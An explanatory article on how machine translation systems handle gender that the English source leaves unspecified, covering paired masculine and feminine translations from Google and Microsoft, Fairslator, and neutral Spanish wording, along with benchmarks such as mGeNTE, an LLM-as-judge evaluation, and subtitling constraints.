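Users can also put the instruction in the translation request. Ivanovs and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 with encouraging results. Sant and colleagues found that careful prompts can greatly reduce gender bias, and Sánchez and colleagues showed that language models can translate into a requested gender without fine-tuning. When Nunziatini and Diego had GPT-4 correct Spanish translations, it fixed 80 percent of the gender problems but also made unnecessary changes.

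Stating the gender is very effective with newer systems. In the Chinese-Portuguese test from early 2026, adding the word for "female" to the source worked every time. A prompt telling the model to check the pronouns might also help it use a cue that it otherwise wouldn't.

A request for fairness is harder to carry out when the sentence gives no cue to the person's gender. "Don't rely on stereotypes" rules out one reason for choosing a gender but doesn't supply another, and a model could follow it by making everyone masculine. "Use masculine and feminine equally often" is clearer, but a model that receives each sentence in a separate request can't balance its choices because it has no access to the earlier ones. If it receives a hundred sentences together, it can alternate, though each person's gender is then arbitrary. The Ukrainian study didn't test prompts of this kind, and its results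 for Anne are no evidence that they would work. A prompt for neutral wording avoids the choice between masculine and feminine.

### The limit of a single output

Every translation still states a gender that the English didn't, whether a remedy switches the system's translations of "doctor" from masculine to feminine or to an even mix of the two.

A remedy can also improve the overall count by switching whole occupations from masculine to feminine, without making any occupation more balanced. Suppose there are ten jobs with ten sentences each, and nine jobs always come out masculine and one always feminine. If a remedy switches four of the masculine jobs to feminine, the masculine share falls from 90 to 50 percent, but each job still gets the same gender in all ten sentences.

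Weakening a preference doesn't remove this problem if the system always picks the more likely form. Choosing at random would produce both genders, and the system could choose once per document to keep the doctor's gender consistent. But readers still couldn't tell that the gender was a guess.

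## Offering both genders or wording the translation neutrally

A translation service can avoid choosing a gender that the English doesn't specify by showing masculine and feminine translations side by side, or by wording a single translation so that it doesn't reveal the person's gender. For "The doctors finished the shift", the two Spanish versions would be *Los médicos terminaron el turno* and *Las médicas terminaron el turno*. A neutral wording might be *El personal médico terminó el turno* ("The medical staff finished the shift").

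### From one English sentence to two translations

Showing both genders takes four steps:

1. **Detect the ambiguity.** A program decides whose gender the English leaves open. In "The lawyer met her driver at the hotel lobby", an example from Microsoft's *Bing's gendered translations tackle bias in translation* (2023), "her" shows that the lawyer is a woman, but nothing shows the driver's gender.
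2. **Produce both versions.** The system translates the sentence twice, once for each gender, or translates it once and rewrites the result.
3. **Check that only gender differs.** If the male doctor "examined" the patient and the female doctor "took a look", the pair would introduce a new bias through its wording.
4. **Display both.** The service labels the versions so that users can tell them apart.

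If the program misses "her" in the first step, the service offers a masculine translation of "lawyer", which is wrong. If it finds a cue that isn't there, the user gets a single translation, as before.

In the second step, Microsoft generates several rewrites of the original translation and discards those that break grammatical agreement. The translation model then scores the rest as translations of the English sentence, and the highest-scoring one becomes the alternative translation.

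### Google's 2018 feature and 2020 redesign

Google Translate began showing both feminine and masculine translations in December 2018. *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018) announced the feature for single English words, such as "surgeon", translated into French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish, and for phrases and sentences translated from Turkish into English.

A list of pronouns was not enough to detect gender ambiguity in Turkish. *Biliyor mu?* contains no pronoun but can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?" Google therefore trained a classifier on thousands of Turkish examples that people had rated as gender-neutral or not. Google estimated that about 10 percent of Turkish queries were ambiguous.

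To produce the two versions, the engineers sorted their training sentences by whether they contained feminine words, masculine words or neither. They added a tag for the requested gender to the start of the source text, so one model could produce either version. The service showed both versions only if each had the requested gender and they were otherwise identical. If any other word differed, the user saw a single translation.

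That check rejected many good pairs because a model that translates the same sentence twice often changes words other than the gendered ones. Johnson (2020) reports in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* that the service failed to show both versions for up to 40 percent of eligible queries. The classifier was another obstacle because each new source language needed its own training data.

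The redesigned system translates the sentence once. If the English translation specifies a gender that the source left open, a second model rewrites it in the other gender. Google trained this rewriter on millions of English sentences in which a program had swapped the pronouns. Where a swap had two possible results, as when "her" could become "him" or "his", a language model picked the more likely sentence. The rewriter produced the requested gender 99 percent of the time.

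Johnson measures success by "bias reduction", the relative fall in how often the service chooses a gender that the source text does not specify. If that rate drops from 90 to 45 percent, the reduction is 50 percent. For Turkish, the reduction rose from 60 percent with the old method to 95 percent with the new one, and it was at least 90 percent for Hungarian, Finnish and Persian. When the service showed two versions, it was right to do so 97 percent of the time.

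All these bias-reduction figures are for translation into English, where often only a pronoun has to change. Google also added English-to-Spanish sentences in 2020, but did so by extending the original three-step method. A Spanish rewriter would have to change articles, nouns and adjectives together, which is much harder than swapping "he" and "she".

The feature also does not always offer both genders in the languages it covers. Google added Finnish in 2020, but Google Translate gave only one gender for each person in the Finnish test by Savoldi and colleagues in February 2025, possibly because the input mentioned two people in two sentences, while the feature handles short texts.

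### What the services offer now

According to Google's help page as of mid-2026, Google Translate offers both versions for single words in several languages, and for short phrases and sentences in fewer. The versions appear in alphabetical order of their labels, so in English "feminine" comes first. Sometimes the service offers only one version and displays the message "Gender-specific translations are limited", so the user at least knows that other translations may be correct. In February 2026, Google added AI-written alternatives with explanations, but Sheets (2026), in *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates*, presents them as help with tone and idioms, not gender.

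In March 2023, Microsoft launched its paired translations from English into Spanish, French and Italian. An example in Microsoft's *Bing Search* gives two labelled Spanish translations of "Let's get our lawyer's opinion on this issue", one with *nuestra abogada* and the other with *nuestro abogado*.

Microsoft also sells developers a translation service to build into their own products. *Announcing a new Azure AI Translator API (Public Preview)* (Doss, 2025) introduced a setting for male, female or neutral translations, which works only when a large language model does the translating. Microsoft (2026) listed this setting among the service's features in June 2026.

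The setting needs care because, according to Doss's table of expected results, it overrides the source text. If the English has "she" and the developer has asked for male, the translation should be male. With no setting and an ambiguous source, the table lists a neutral translation, or a "random" gender if the language has no neutral term. The choice is unlikely to be random in practice, because GPT-4o, one of the two language models in the preview, mostly used masculine forms in the tests by Hackenbuchner and colleagues.

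DeepL requires more work from the user. On its website, users can click a word in the translation and choose a replacement from a list, which may include the other gender. DeepL warns that choosing an alternative can change the structure of the sentence, and it doesn't offer alternatives for translated files. This feature helps users who already know that *médico* could be *médica*, but someone who can't read Spanish has no reason to look for an alternative.

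It is less clear whether Apple has such a feature. Michal Měchura's paper for the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies (GITT 2026)* lists Apple among companies with features for rewriting gender or forms of address. The only evidence he cites is a 2024 research paper by Apple and the University of Southern California, which describes a method, not a product.

### Eight translations for three people

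*Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* deals with sentences about several people. Earlier methods offered one version with everyone masculine and another with everyone feminine. For "The secretary was angry with the boss", they left out the translations in which the secretary and the boss have different genders.

With *n* people of unspecified gender, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. Three people give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 translations and ten give 1,024, so a service can't simply list them. It can instead show one sentence with a choice at each word or phrase that depends on gender. For "The doctor was tired and asked the nurse to call the lawyer", the compact form would be:

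(*El médico* | *La médica*) *estaba* (*cansado* | *cansada*) *y pidió* (*al enfermero* | *a la enfermera*) *que llamara* (*al abogado* | *a la abogada*).

This has four choices for only three people, because "tired" must agree with "doctor". Choosing independently in each bracket would give 16 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, such as those with *el médico* and *cansada*. The system therefore has to record which person each choice belongs to. If the user chooses the feminine form for the doctor, both *la médica* and *cansada* appear.

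Garg and colleagues train a translation model to write this compact form directly, with special tokens around each choice. One attention head learns to point from each choice to the right English noun. The training penalty becomes:

L = L<sub>translation</sub> − (λ/*k*) Σ ln *P*<sub>i</sub>

Here *k* is the number of choices in the sentence, *P*<sub>i</sub> is the weight the head assigns to the correct noun for choice *i*, and λ scales the penalty. A weight of 1 adds nothing to the penalty, while a weight of 0.1 adds 2.3λ/*k*.

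Ordinary training data has only one gender per translation, so the team built a program to add the other. It finds ambiguous nouns in the English, makes an all-masculine and an all-feminine version of the human translation, merges the two and links each gender choice to a noun. The next table shows how well the model did after training on this enriched data. The last column gives the BLEU gap, which is the difference between the scores for masculine and feminine translations, first for an ordinary model and then for the new one.

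| Target language | Sentences given a choice that needed one | Sentences needing a choice that got one | Choices linked to the right person | BLEU gap, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94.3% | 92.0% | 92.5% | 10.4 / 1.0 |
| Portuguese | 92.2% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 12.5 / 1.1 |
| Italian | 93.7% | 89.4% | 94.6% | 11.6 / 3.2 |
| German | 86.7% | 87.5% | 94.2% | 8.6 / 0.8 |
| French | 87.3% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 8.1 / 0.8 |
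| Russian | 80.7% | 77.2% | 91.0% | 5.3 / 1.5 |

General translation quality fell by at most 0.7 BLEU points. The method transferred from the other languages to Italian, for which the team had no examples with marked choices.

The model's masculine-feminine pairs matched those in the human translation less often, 62 percent of the time in Spanish and only 38 percent in Russian. Much of this mismatch is probably harmless, since a model that offers *el doctor* and *la doctora* where the human wrote *el médico* and *la médica* has made no mistake about gender. When the team's data program worked directly on the human translations, so that wording couldn't differ, the Spanish figure was 88 percent.

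### Fairslator asks the user

Fairslator, which Měchura started in 2022 as a personal project, takes the output of any translation system, looks for ambiguities in the source text and prompts the user to resolve them. It then rewrites the translation to match the answers. The current version works from English into German, French, Czech and Irish. Besides gender, it handles forms of address, such as the choice between German *du* and *Sie* for "you".

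Asking the user has an advantage over displaying two full translations, because a user who doesn't read the target language can still say whether the doctor is a man or a woman. However, the question interrupts the user, and some users won't know the answer.

The University of Vienna is backing a complete rewrite of the tool, which was still at the planning stage in June 2026. Měchura calls the existing software a proof of concept and plans an open-source version that others can add languages to. The new version would analyse the source and its translation, including which words refer to the same person. It would then compare the pair with a catalogue of patterns known to indicate an arbitrary choice, and prepare questions and reworded translations. Professional translators could accept a reworded translation with one click. If this works reliably, it could remove much of the correction time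 that Savoldi and colleagues measured for feminine translations.

### Neutral wording in Spanish

A neutral translation avoids choosing a gender, but it loses some meaning or reads less well. The table shows three ways to translate "The doctors finished the shift".

| Method | Spanish | Literal meaning | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective noun | *El personal médico terminó el turno* | The medical staff finished the shift | May include people who aren't doctors |
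| Paraphrase | *Quienes ejercen la medicina terminaron el turno* | Those who practise medicine finished the shift | Formal, and sounds like doctors in general |
| Gender-invariant noun | *Cada profesional de la medicina terminó el turno* | Each medical professional finished the shift | Wider than "doctor", and "each" replaces "the" |

The noun *profesional* has one form for men and women, but the article in *los profesionales* is masculine. *Cada* ("each") avoids this because it doesn't change for gender.

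In Spanish, it is harder to refer neutrally to one doctor than to several. A collective noun doesn't fit one person, and *profesional* in the singular needs *el* or *la*, which marks gender. *La persona que ejerce la medicina* ("the person who practises medicine") is neutral, since *persona* is grammatically feminine whatever the person's gender, but hardly any Spanish speaker would say it about a particular doctor. Italian *l'assistente* is both neutral and ordinary, so the difficulty depends on the noun as much as on the language.

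Unbabel, a translation company, tells its translators in such cases to imagine showing the options to a hundred native speakers and to pick the one that the fewest would notice as odd.

Even expert translators sometimes change the meaning when they avoid marking gender. In one human reference translation from *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, the English "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law" becomes *Hay pensionistas que están a favor*, "There are pensioners who are in favour". The Spanish is gender-neutral, but it turns a claim about pensioners in general into a claim about some of them. The Italian version, *Le persone pensionate sono favorevoli*, keeps the original claim.

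### Paired forms and new endings

Paired forms name both genders, either in full, as in *los médicos y las médicas*, or shortened, as in *los/as médicos/as*. They make men and women equally visible rather than hiding gender. In the experiment by Brohmer and colleagues, German pairs brought more women to mind than neutral wording did. But pairs become clumsy when adjectives have to agree, as in *el médico o la médica*, *cansado o cansada* for a tired doctor. They also leave out people who are neither men nor women.

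Some writers use new word endings that are meant to include everyone. Some Spanish speakers replace *-o* and *-a* with *-e*, as in *les médiques*. Some Italian writers use the letter *ə*, and German writers may put a colon inside the word, as in *Ärzt:innen*. These forms are short and can make non-binary people visible. However, many readers don't know them or object to them, and a translation that uses them may seem to take a political position that the English author didn't.

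Researchers who study non-binary language distinguish between indirect forms, which avoid gender with existing words, and direct forms, which use new pronouns or endings. An indirect form is usually enough for an engineer whose gender is unknown, but if someone uses "they" as a personal pronoun, it can hide an identity that was clear in the English.

### How often systems choose neutral wording

By default, machine translation systems rarely use neutral wording to preserve ambiguity. Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, tested 21 systems from the 2024 WMT translation competition with English dialogue such as "'You're arrogant', he replied." They chose adjectives because these are often easy to translate neutrally. In Spanish, for example, "arrogant" can be translated as *altanero* (masculine) or *altanera* (feminine), but also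 as *arrogante*, which has the same form for any gender.

The team compared sentences that reveal a person's gender with matching ones that don't. On average, 39 percent of the Spanish adjectives were neutral when the gender was known. If the systems had used neutral words to preserve ambiguity, that share would have risen when the gender was unknown. For people referred to only as "I" or "you", the neutral share changed by no more than three percentage points in any system or language, and most systems used more masculine forms when the gender was unknown.

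The pronoun "they" had an effect in only five combinations of system and language, none of them Spanish. The largest effect was for Claude 3.5 in Icelandic, where the share of neutral translations rose from 22 to 40 percent. Most of the increase came from double endings, such as a bracketed *(ur)* for the masculine. Dawkins and colleagues counted these as attempts at neutrality, although these endings cover only two genders.

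*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* shows that explicit instructions help, using mGeNTE, the largest test of neutral translation. mGeNTE extends GeNTE, an earlier English-Italian collection, to Spanish, German and Greek. It has 1,500 sentences from the European Parliament for each language. Half contain a gender cue and should get a gendered translation, while the rest leave gender open and should get a neutral one. Each sentence comes with human translations of both kinds.

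The study tested five open models, all from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi 4 14B. The prompt explained when to be neutral and gave four examples. Each model had to label the English sentence "gendered" or "neutral" before translating it. This separates recognising an ambiguity from producing a neutral translation.

The models were good at recognising ambiguity, with average label scores between 0.88 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also reliably used the right gender when the English stated one. They were much less reliable at producing neutral translations. In many combinations of model and language, the model gave a neutral translation for fewer than half of the sentences it had labelled "neutral".

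Italian and Greek had the lowest rates of neutral translation. Weaker translation in general might explain the Greek result, but the Italian translations were otherwise good. Qwen was the best model overall, and its translations agreed with the labels most often in Spanish and German. Giving the models a list of neutralising techniques and describing them as specialists in neutral language raised the rates, especially for the larger models. Without either, Llama 3.3 70B did no better than the small models.

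An analysis of Qwen, which estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output, suggests why the right label often didn't lead to the right translation. The task description mattered most for the label, while the neutral examples and the list of techniques mattered more for the translation. The word "neutral", which the model had just written as the label, contributed about equally to neutral and gendered translations. The model seems to treat labeling and translation as largely separate tasks.

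### Judging neutrality automatically

Evaluating a neutral translation by comparing it with a human one doesn't work well, because there are many ways to avoid gender. When three translators neutralised the same 200 sentences, all three used identical wording in only 9 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the language, so a word-matching score would penalise most good translations.

*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* used GPT-4o as a judge instead. The judge works in four stages:

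1. It extracts every phrase in the translation that refers to people.
2. It labels each phrase masculine, feminine or neutral by what it reveals about the person. Grammatical gender alone doesn't count.
3. It checks each gendered phrase for a matching cue in the English.
4. It classifies the whole sentence as correctly gendered, wrongly gendered or neutral.

A sentence with even one gendered phrase doesn't count as neutral, so a translation that refers to three people neutrally but genders a fourth fails. First names don't count as gender cues, so the judge would classify a feminine translation of "Maria is a doctor" as wrongly gendered, which is stricter than most readers would be.

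Native speakers checked 1,000 translations, and GPT-4o agreed with them 92 percent of the time. Agreement was 96 percent for Spanish but 89 percent for German and Greek, so small differences between models in those two languages are unreliable. OpenAI can also change or withdraw GPT-4o, which would make later results hard to compare. The best open alternative, Qwen 2.5 72B, agreed with the native speakers 85 percent of the time.

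### When neutral wording hides a stated gender

Neutral wording loses information when the English states the gender. One mGeNTE sentence reads "I trust the Commissioner will promise that he will exercise extra vigilance". Its neutral Italian version uses *il membro della Commissione*, "the member of the Commission", and does not show that the Commissioner is a man. The test's designers wrote such versions for comparison, but they count a neutral translation of this sentence as a failure.

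Neutralising a stated gender loses little unless the gender matters to the meaning. For example, "The engineer said she had been the only woman on the team" makes little sense if the translation hides that the engineer is a woman. A system that always neutralises would also make women less visible in articles about female judges or athletes. The five models in the mGeNTE test mostly kept stated genders, but they had instructions to do so, which a blanket request for neutral output would not include.

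Daems, Van Hee and Van Muylem, also in the proceedings of GITT 2026, compared the Dutch subtitles of the Netflix series *Sex Education* with a machine translation, looking at how each referred to Cal, a non-binary character who uses "they". The human subtitlers used a recognisable non-binary pronoun, such as *die* or *hen*, in 29 of 36 cases and avoided the issue in the other seven. The machine translation used a plural pronoun in 26 cases, as if Cal were several people.

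### Screens, subtitles and files

For short texts on a screen, offering two gendered versions is more exact than wording the translation neutrally. Each version keeps the meaning and ordinary wording of the English, and together they show that the English doesn't specify gender. But that information is lost when the user copies only one. A recipient who sees only *la médica* can't tell whether the sender knew the doctor's gender or just copied the first version.

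In subtitles there is no room for two versions, and viewers can't choose between them. Length is also a problem for the alternatives to a plain masculine or feminine form:

| Translation of "The doctor finished the shift" | Characters |
|---|---|
| *El médico terminó el turno* | 26 |
| *El médico o la médica terminó el turno* | 38 |
| *La persona que ejerce la medicina terminó el turno* | 50 |

A subtitle line usually holds about 40 characters, so the neutral version needs a second line. Human subtitlers often don't need neutral wording, because they can see the doctor on screen. A text-only translation system doesn't have the picture, so for subtitles it would be better to give it the character's gender than to neutralise every sentence.

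Viewers' reactions to unfamiliar forms also matter. Daems and colleagues showed 77 people a 90-second scene about Cal with one of three sets of Dutch pronouns. Viewers found the machine's plural pronouns the least suitable. An earlier Dutch study cited by the team found that *hen* as a subject didn't make a text harder to understand, but readers liked the text less unless it explained that the person was non-binary. Most of the viewers were under 36, and the team recruited them through its own contacts, so a general audience might be less accepting. The results are also about a person with a known identity, and viewers may react differently to a new pronoun for an unspecified doctor.

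Neutral wording suits bulk translation better than offering both genders, because nobody will choose between versions of ten thousand sentences. But errors are also harder to catch in bulk, and developers who select translations by an automatic quality score would tend to reject neutral versions, because most of the scoring models that Zaranis and colleagues tested rate them lower than gendered ones. Language models are also slower than standard translation models and handle less text at a time. In Microsoft's preview, a request to a standard model could contain 1,000 texts of up to 50,000 characters each, compared with 50 texts of up to 5,000 for a language model.

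A company translating its staff handbook could use neutral wording where a natural form exists and paired forms for the remaining job titles. For a document about particular people, a tool could list everyone whose gender is unclear, ask about each person once, and apply the answers throughout. The tool would need to track each person across many pages, whereas Garg and colleagues' method treats each sentence separately.
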